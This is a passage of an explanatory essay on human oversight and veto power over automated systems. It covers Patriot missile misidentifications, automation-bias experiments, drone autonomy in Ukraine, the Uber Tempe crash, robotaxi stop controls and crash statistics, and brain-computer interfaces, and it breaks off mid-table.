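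The reviews differed on how much to blame the people involved in the F/A-18 loss. A military investigation found that soldiers had broken launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the battalion officer for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had acted as the Army trained them to and probably never knew they were shooting at an aircraft.

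The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq had no more missiles to fire, so the rule did no harm in that war. The Army later changed its training to teach operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when crews met situations they had not practised. He thinks that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the crew formally has a veto.

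### How people respond to a machine's advice

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It worked as follows:

1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised five times with feedback.
2. They then classified ten aircraft, each partly hidden, in 7 or 10 seconds.
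3. In most rounds they next received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. It came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as thoroughly tested or still in training.
4. They could then keep their answer or change it.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the task was harder or the adviser had been thoroughly tested. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

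But this measure counts every change of answer, including from wrong to right. In the practice rounds, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5, hardly better than guessing between friend and enemy, so it was reasonable for many of them to accept advice. The results are therefore better evidence of who is open to influence than of who would approve a wrong attack.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier aircraft, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for the cadets' better practice results. Military training may explain the difference,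 but the cadets also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar.

Real operators may accept more wrong advice than this. The participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a Patriot operator starts with the computer's symbol. The figures also leave out people who made the same mistake as the AI from the start and so had no answer to change.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Since the advice was right only about half the time, this figure probably includes many trials in which people already had the right answer and kept it.

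People can also do harm by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected the ship's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. The Navy's investigation made a narrower point, that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending.

People may catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as the machine improves. In a review of earlier experiments, Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people followed wrong advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the same is true of weapons, halving a weapon's error rate may not halve the number of wrong attacks, because its operators will miss more of the errors that remain.

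### Ukraine: many targets and few operators

Ukraine's Avengers software can identify 12,000 targets a week. Validating them at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or 25 analysts working 40 hours a week. At one minute each, five analysts could do it. The number of targets alone therefore doesn't make human approval a formality, but targets don't appear evenly over a week, and Ukraine is short of people. The Cipher Brief reports that frontline units operate at 50–60% of their authorised strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week.

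Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to remove drone operators from the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. Remote control protects operators and still lets them approve or veto a strike. In late 2025, operators in safe places used armed ground robots to hold frontline positions for 45 days. But a distant operator depends entirely on a communications link, which the enemy will try to jam.

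Drones often lose their radio link close to the target, because of jamming or because hills and buildings block the signal as the drones descend. A common remedy is software that lets the operator pick a target on the video and then steers the drone there by itself. The operator has approved the attack but can't stop it once the link is gone. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, nobody can call off the strike during the last 20 seconds, even if a civilian walks into view. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam, so the operator keeps the veto until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

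The Cipher Brief says most systems still have an operator in or on the loop, and autonomy mainly helps drones navigate through jamming, guide themselves at the end of the flight and avoid collisions. Reports that a drone has chosen and attacked a target with no link to an operator are hard to check, because public information often doesn't show what part people played. A video of the impact looks the same whether an operator picked the target before the link failed or the software picked it afterwards. Manufacturers and armies may also have reasons to exaggerate what their drones can do.

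In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020, and that the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The report did not clearly establish that the drones had attacked anyone in that mode, though news outlets described their use as possibly the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The manufacturer said the drone could not attack without an operator's command.

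### What American policy requires

The main US policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version of January 2023 says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Its main requirements for autonomous weapons are:

- Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
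- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
- Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them.

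The policy does not require senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. It therefore allows management by exception for defensive jobs like Patriot's.

Under the directive's definitions, a drone that follows a vehicle its operator chose is semi-autonomous, while one that searches an area and chooses a vehicle itself is autonomous. The two may use almost the same software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating these definitions and notes that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The June 2026 memorandum ordered an update of the directive, so the 2023 wording is now a less certain guide to future policy.

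### The talks in Geneva

Humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. States have discussed creating one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

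About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Ukraine was among the states that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol, though it uses such technology itself, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

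The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, so supporters could pursue a treaty elsewhere without everyone's consent, though the states most likely to use the weapons might then refuse to join.

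The experts have already agreed on some possible elements of an instrument. Their draft text of May 2025 called for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias, as Kahn and colleagues note. It would be hard to verify that a state had taken such measures, because it is easier for an inspector to check whether a weapon has a veto button than whether its operators are willing to press it.

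### Where human judgement belongs

Hawley thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. They would have to stay alert through uneventful hours and then understand a crisis within seconds. On this view, the important decisions come earlier, when people choose what kinds of target a weapon may attack, where, and for how long. The Cipher Brief similarly argues that accountability has to be part of a system's design and can't rest on an operator's final click under fire.

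The Tornado inquiry gives this view some support. Criteria based on Iraq's known missiles might have kept the computer from classifying the aircraft as a missile. If planners had taken the Patriot batteries into account, they might also have sent the aircraft home by another route. Neither measure would have required anyone to react within a minute.

A person at the controls doesn't necessarily judge the target. Ekelhof (2019) studied how air forces plan strikes and pointed out that a pilot may drop a bomb on coordinates that other people have chosen, without seeing what is there. Much of the human control over such an attack comes from the planners, lawyers and commanders who prepared it.

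Supporters of control at the moment of attack reply that planners can't foresee everything. An ambulance may stop beside the target, or soldiers may start to surrender. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Software can respond only to the changes it can detect, and if nobody is watching the weapon, there may be no one to notice a mistake. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts the rest.

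People can sometimes intervene after launch. Crews of remotely piloted aircraft can steer a laser-guided missile away from its target if a civilian appears while the missile is in flight. To do this, they need a working link, a clear view, enough time to react and a safe place for the missile to land.

A NATO attack on a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia in 1999 is evidence both for and against the value of a human veto. An American airman was guiding a missile by its camera when a passenger train came onto the bridge. NATO's commander said the airman had less than a second to react, and the missile hit the train. The crew then attacked the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. A human veto came too late to stop the first missile, but the crew knew about the train before the second attack and had time to stop. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war-crimes tribunal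 was divided over whether the second attack was reckless, though it recommended no investigation.

The two positions are compatible when there is time to intervene and a working link, because commanders can set strict limits beforehand and still let an operator call off the attack. They conflict when the weapon acts too fast for a person to stop it or has lost its link. Supporters of control by design would still allow such a weapon within tight limits. That is easiest to defend for a system that shoots down missiles over the sea, where civilians are rare and a delay could let a missile sink the ship. It is much harder to defend for a drone searching a town for soldiers, because planners can't know who will be in the street when it arrives.

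Where a veto is possible, its value depends more on what the person knows than on whether she is present. The Patriot crew in Kuwait were present and had a minute to decide, but almost everything they knew about the Tornado came from the system they were supposed to check. Someone many miles away who knew more about the air traffic would have had a better chance of recognising it as friendly. It is unknown how often operators with good information stop wrong attacks. Armed forces investigate friendly-fire deaths and sometimes publish the results, but they rarely publish records of attacks that an operator called off.

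## Stopping a vehicle that drives itself

Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who saw only what their system showed them, a test driver in a self-driving car can look through the windscreen and has a steering wheel and a brake pedal. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an operator with that view and those controls failed to stop a self-driving car before it killed a pedestrian, the first such death on record.

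The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. It was travelling at about 45 mph at night when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The table follows the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
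|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving itself at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
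| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The system disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

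Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had also turned off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. To avoid unnecessary braking, the company had come to depend almost entirely on the operator to veto the car's actions.

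According to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 21 metres from the woman when the delay began, about the distance it needed to stop with the brakes fully on. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so if it had braked fully at that point, the car would probably still have hit her, but at perhaps half the speed or less. Removing the delay alone would not have slowed the car that much, because the system also limited how quickly its braking could build up, and at the permitted rate it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. Uber later removed the delay and quadrupled that rate.

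### A second person in the car

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The lower figure assumes that the operator first saw her as the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact. Braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time.

The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a video throughout. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber had identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. But supervisors rarely checked the cabin videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

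Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made note-taking easier and gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The second person had no brake pedal but could have spotted a hazard or, long before any emergency, challenged a driver who was watching a video. Having someone else in the car would also have reminded the driver of her duties.

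Uber went back to two people in each car when it resumed testing that December. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

### How long a driver takes to take over

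When a self-driving car reaches its limits and asks the driver to take over, she may be doing something else. She has to notice the request, look up, work out what is happening, put her hands and feet back on the controls and choose what to do. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average take-over times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. Each time was measured from the request, or from the event itself if there was no request, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button.

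The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds (standard deviation 1.45). The shortest was 0.69 seconds, and the longest, almost 20 seconds, followed a request that began a 60-second countdown. The figures below come from experiments that compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
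| Watching something without holding it | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time. A long takeover time therefore isn't always a sign of danger, since the driver may have checked her mirrors first. In the most urgent scenarios, drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds. That would have been too late in Tempe if the operator had first seen the woman after the bend, but an operator watching the road with her foot above the brake should have been faster.

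An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took, and they matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more between drivers in experiments where the average was longer. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and many participants took over more than once, which made them faster. Takeover time also covers only the period up to the driver's first action, which may be the wrong one.

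*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to takeover times about 65% shorter, and displays projected in the driver's line of sight to times about 15% shorter. It also links heavier traffic to faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer when they had to consider other road users. Traffic may keep drivers alert but also give them more to check before acting, so its effect could depend on the situation.

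### Why watching gets harder

Takeover experiments measure how people respond to an event, but an operator like the one in Tempe also has to stay alert when nothing happens. Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour.

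As a self-driving vehicle improves, its test driver, like a weapons crew, may become worse at catching its failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do simulated flying tasks while a computer monitored the engines. The participants noticed only about a third of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability varied.

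Even a driver who is watching the road may not intervene in time. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a car that drove almost perfectly on a test track for half an hour and then failed to avoid an obstacle. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would have classed these drivers as attentive.

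### Ten seconds, then an automatic stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver having to watch, on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, which came into force in 2021. According to *ALKS*, a summary by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane, while the later one allows up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

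The handover works as follows:

1. The car asks the driver to take over as soon as it detects an unexpected problem. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it asks early enough to stop before reaching it. Any film on the car's own screens switches off.
2. The car keeps driving, and within four seconds it makes the request more insistent.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins an automatic stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It may start at once if the car or its driving system has failed severely.
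4. The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes gently. It stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes safely, in a better place such as the hard shoulder.
5. It stays there until someone drives it by hand.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average in the takeover experiments, though a few experiments had longer averages. Zhang and colleagues discuss two earlier reviews, which suggest that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and that ten seems adequate. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and needs about 160 more to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal limit. A handover this slow is acceptable when lane markings are missing ahead, but much too slow when a person steps into the road.

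The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for emergencies. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake as hard as necessary or steer around the obstacle, without waiting for the driver. Uber's system did the reverse and held off braking when the operator had the least time to react. Under the regulation, if the driver doesn't respond, the car stops, a default that Happee, who co-wrote the takeover analysis, also favoured. But a car that stops in a motorway lane risks being hit from behind.

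The driver can still override the car at any time by steering or braking. To prevent false vetoes, the off switch must guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. The car must also keep checking that the driver is able to take over. It must detect at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and if she doesn't react within 15 seconds, it signals her to take over. A driver who fell asleep could therefore travel for 55 seconds before the car began an automatic stop, even if it did so as soon as the ordinary ten-second rule allowed.

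### Who can stop a car with no driver

A robotaxi has nobody to hand control to. Several people can still influence it, but most can only make a request to the car or the company that runs it.

| Person | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the passenger seat | Order the car to stop or pull over | Can't steer around a hazard |
| Passenger | Ask the car to pull over, or call the company | The car chooses where and when to stop |
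| Remote assistant | Answer the car's questions or suggest a path; at some companies, move it remotely | Needs a working link and enough staff |
| Police or firefighters | Signal to the car, call the company, or drive it by hand if it has controls | Can take minutes |
| Bystander | Stand in the way | Dangerous, and works only if the car detects them |

The monitor in the front seat has the most direct control. SlashGear's *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed* (2026) describes Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin as a small operation with human monitors in that seat. In a passenger's video from June 2025, a monitor pressed an on-screen button to stop the car when it was heading for the same parking space as a delivery van. He had a veto but no override, since he could stop the car but not drive it.

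A Waymo passenger can press a button to end the ride early. The car then looks for a suitable place to pull over, which may be some way ahead. This works well for a passenger who feels ill, but it is too slow for one who sees a cyclist the car has not detected.

Waymo's remote assistants don't normally steer. When a situation is ambiguous, the car sends them images and a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and its software uses the answer to plan a path. The assistants therefore can't prevent a collision that develops in a second or two. A remote driver could do more but would depend on the connection. If the video and the returning command take a total of 0.3 seconds to transmit, a car going 25 mph travels more than three metres in that time.

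If the link fails, a car with its driving software on board can keep driving until it meets a situation it can't resolve, then stop or pull over. In such a situation, the car needs a remote assistant's approval to proceed, and it waits if nobody answers.

### When the answer doesn't come

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for confirmation to a remote assistant. So many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood still at junctions, adding to the jams. Waymo suspended the service and later changed its software so that the cars would handle such junctions more decisively.

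A system that works on ordinary days can fail this way. In a hypothetical case where each answer takes 30 seconds, one person working without a pause can help 20 cars in ten minutes, but the company needs 25 people if 500 cars ask for help in that time. A company that staffs for normal demand will have too few people whenever all its cars have the same problem, which is when the answers matter most to everyone else on the road.

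An automatic stop can also do harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull off the road, dragging her about six metres. A human driver might also have hit her, but would probably have stayed put after realising that someone was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Regulators can therefore veto a whole fleet, but far too slowly to affect a single journey.

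People nearby may have information that the car lacks. In October 2025, a woman in San Francisco crouched beside a stopped Waymo to coax a cat out from underneath. The car drove off and killed the cat. She could have alerted a human driver by knocking on the window.

In January 2023, firefighters in San Francisco broke the window of a Cruise car to stop it driving over their hoses. That year, the city's fire chief complained that robotaxis had got in the way dozens of times.

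Pressing a button or calling for help doesn't always end a journey in a self-driving car promptly. In December 2024, a Waymo passenger on his way to the airport in Arizona filmed his car repeatedly circling a car park while he asked a company representative on the phone to stop it. He eventually got out of the loop, but with a human driver he could have ended the ride at once by asking, without involving customer support.

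People outside a driverless car sometimes have too much power to stop it. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and pestered the woman inside for her phone number, while the car waited for them to move. A human driver might have reversed away. Always yielding to a person in front of the car protects pedestrians but lets anyone trap the passengers.

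Public bodies may have no means of intervening. In late 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were running. Waymo declined and relied on software updates, which it also filed as a recall. The district could complain to regulators but couldn't keep the cars off the road.

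### Removing the wheel and the pedals

Most robotaxis have kept a steering wheel and pedals because federal safety standards were written for cars with drivers. In June 2026, according to SlashGear, the US Department of Transportation proposed allowing automated vehicles without a brake pedal. On 30 July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gave Zoox, which Amazon owns, its first exemption for commercial robotaxis. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists parts of eight standards that Zoox need not meet, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wipers.

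Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of these vehicles over two years, and that the company says more than half a million people have already ridden in its vehicles. The exemption also lets NHTSA authorise changes to where and how the vehicles may operate as the technology develops. In effect, the regulator must approve each expansion, but nobody in the vehicle has control of a brake. Zoox also needs permission from each state. Federal performance standards for automated driving don't exist yet, and Hunton describes a three-year, $5 million programme to gather data for them.

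Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, argues that manual controls make no sense in a vehicle that no human is meant to drive. Leaving them out could also be safer, since a passenger who can reach a wheel or pedal can knock it or grab it in a panic. DeMattia, in *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis*, replies that someone may still need to move the car. He points out that Morrison has also called on companies to keep their cars from blocking emergency services, and has warned of the dangers of moving them remotely. A steering wheel would let a police officer drive the car out of the way. A small control unit that works only at walking pace could also allow this, but only if emergency crews could reach it without waiting for the company.

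California's rules focus on how officials contact the company. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, companies that run cars without a human operator on board must keep a phone line for emergency services and fit each car with a voice link to a remote person. Officials can also send an electronic message that closes an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. New state regulations require companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. These deadlines would help keep robotaxis away from a large fire, but they are too long to help a firefighter stop one that is about to roll over a hose.

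Passengers' stop controls have had less attention in American rules. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires that passengers be able to request an automatic stop. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a United Nations working party considered amendments in January 2026 to adapt 11 existing regulations, including Regulation 157, to automated driving systems. A brake pedal acts directly on the wheels, while software determines how the vehicle carries out a stop request. An override differs from a request for one in the same way.

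### Crash rates without a driver

The strongest argument against insisting on a human veto is that cars without a driver seem to crash less. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same cities. The peer-reviewed study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths were 85% less common, but there were so few that the true reduction could be anywhere from about 39% to 99%.

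Waymo employed most of the authors and supplied the mileage. But companies must report their crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check the counts. A separate comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024) used liability claims, which don't depend on how the company classifies its crashes. It counted two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

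These results have several limits:

- Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. Human drivers would therefore have had less than one death in 56.7 million miles, which is too few for a comparison. Waymo has since driven much further, but its later figures on its own website are not peer-reviewed.
- The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers and old cars. Beating that average is good for public safety, but doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober professional in a new car.
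- The driving was mostly on city streets in mild climates, and the results apply to Waymo alone. A company with weaker software can't borrow its record.
- Crash rates leave out blocked fire engines, trapped passengers and stalled traffic.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), independent of the companies, compared about 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones in *Nature Communications*. They found that automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most situations, but odds about five times as high at dawn and dusk and twice as high in turns. Many of the automated vehicles had a test driver on board, and the study lacked mileage for each condition, so its results are more useful for finding weak spots than for measuring overall safety.

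Waymo's record shows that a car can have a low crash rate with nobody in the driver's seat. But the cars still had remote assistants, a button for passengers and a steering wheel that company staff could use to rescue the car, so the record is not evidence that every human check is useless.

### Would a passenger's brake help?

Passengers sometimes protest when a human driver takes risks, and in a robotaxi a brake would let them stop the car themselves. The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose four in every million robotaxi trips are heading for a crash with injuries, passengers would prevent half of these, and they stop the car needlessly on one trip in 1,000. Per million trips, they would prevent two crashes and cause 1,000 false vetoes, or 500 for each crash prevented.

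Suppose a brake causes 500 needless stops for every injury crash it prevents. If each needless stop only delays the car by a minute at the kerb, 500 of them are worth accepting to avoid an injury. But if the car brakes as hard as it can in moving traffic, some of the cars behind will hit it. If one needless stop in 500 injures somebody, the brake will cause as many injury crashes as it prevents. As the car's driving improves, there are fewer crashes left to prevent, but needless stops remain as frequent as before.

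The assumption that passengers would prevent half of the crashes is also generous. Drivers in experiments needed almost three seconds on average to respond, usually after an alert, and a passenger reading her phone gets no alert. In many robotaxi crashes, another vehicle hits the robotaxi, sometimes when it is standing still, and braking wouldn't help. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car near a school. Few passengers could have found a stop button before the impact, and by then, according to the company, the car had already braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph.

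A button that makes the car pull over gently would cause less harm if pressed by mistake, but it would do little in the last seconds before a crash. It is more useful for problems that last a minute or more, such as a car that keeps circling, smoke in the cabin or a flooded street ahead. A passenger then has time to notice the problem, and she may know something the sensors don't detect.

Pausing would often be enough, as in Herrmann's self-parking example. Herrmann adds that users should be able to tell clearly when the automated process has resumed. A robotaxi could have a button that makes it wait at the kerb until the passenger says it can go on. The woman with the cat would have needed a similar button on the outside, but people like the men who stood in front of the Waymo could use it to trap a passenger. A company could limit this misuse by having the outside button hold the car for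 only a few seconds while a remote assistant looked at the cameras, provided that someone was free to answer.

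## Control by brain signals: what others can still stop

People near someone using a brain-computer interface (BCI) can shout at the user to stop, whereas a passenger in a robotaxi has no driver to shout at. But people near a BCI user may not know when to shout, because the user can command a machine without moving.

### From brain signal to command

A BCI turns brain activity into an action in several steps:

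1. Electrodes on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside it pick up electrical activity.
2. The equipment amplifies the signal and converts it into digital data.
3. Software called a decoder compares the data with patterns recorded while the user was practising.
4. If the data match a pattern closely enough, the decoder issues the command linked to it.
5. The machine carries out the command.

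A bystander normally sees only the machine's movement. Someone watching a cursor drift towards the wrong button has a moment to object before it gets there, but if the machine is a gun, the first visible sign may be the shot.

In an active BCI, the user deliberately performs a mental task, such as imagining a movement of her right hand. A reactive BCI uses the brain's response to something she sees, hears or feels. In a common spelling program, letters flash on a screen while she concentrates on the one she wants, and the software detects her brain's response about 300 milliseconds after that letter flashes. She still controls the result because she can stop paying attention.

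*Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) describes a reactive brain-computer interface that leaves the user less control. The user looks for a certain kind of object while images flash past, one every 200 to 500 milliseconds. The brain responds about 250 to 500 milliseconds after such an object appears, before the user is aware of seeing it, and the computer acts on that response.

Even an active BCI may act on something the user hasn't decided to do. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, describes a paralysed chess player who considers advancing a pawn one square, then two. Considering a move and deciding on it involve overlapping brain activity, and no known marker separates them, so the decoder might play a move he was only considering. Requiring a stronger signal might not help, because people differ in how vividly they imagine things, and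 someone can vividly imagine a move without deciding to make it.

Mehta makes a philosophical argument and reports no case in which this happened. The player in the example is Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from the company Neuralink. He plays by moving a cursor, so merely thinking about a pawn may do nothing. The risk would be greater with a BCI that decoded the user's goals directly.

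### What BCIs control in 2026

Paralysed people in clinical trials use implants to control computers. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own statements, reports 21 participants by January 2026. Several could select targets on a screen about as fast as an able-bodied person using a mouse, some typed up to 40 words a minute, and one fed himself with a robotic arm.

In November, Neuralink said it had worked with more than 30 participants and that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, whose results can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the approval covers only the trial, not the implant itself.

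There is less evidence for newer functions. During a 72-hour session at the home of a man with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles, engineers linked his implant to an AI agent. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that when he imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" and then stated a task, the agent took over the computer to carry it out. He could also speak on the phone in a synthetic voice. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), Neuralink has tested these prototypes with one person and published no detailed data on their accuracy or reliability.

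The session also replaced the physical button that started and ended decoding with software that detects when the user is trying to speak. This helps someone who may soon be unable to press a button. But by pressing the button, the user also approved the decoding, and the press could show a carer that the system was about to turn his brain signals into words. The engineers added a different cue for people on the phone, an automatic greeting that can explain that the caller is using an assistive device.

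Military uses are harder to assess. The introduction to Gielas's article says the United States and China are field-testing BCIs, but the article describes no test of a brain-controlled weapon. Koecke cites forecasts that such links between people and machines will dominate military systems by the early 2030s, though she concedes that brain-controlled weapons may never appear.

| Use | Status in late 2026 |
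|---|---|
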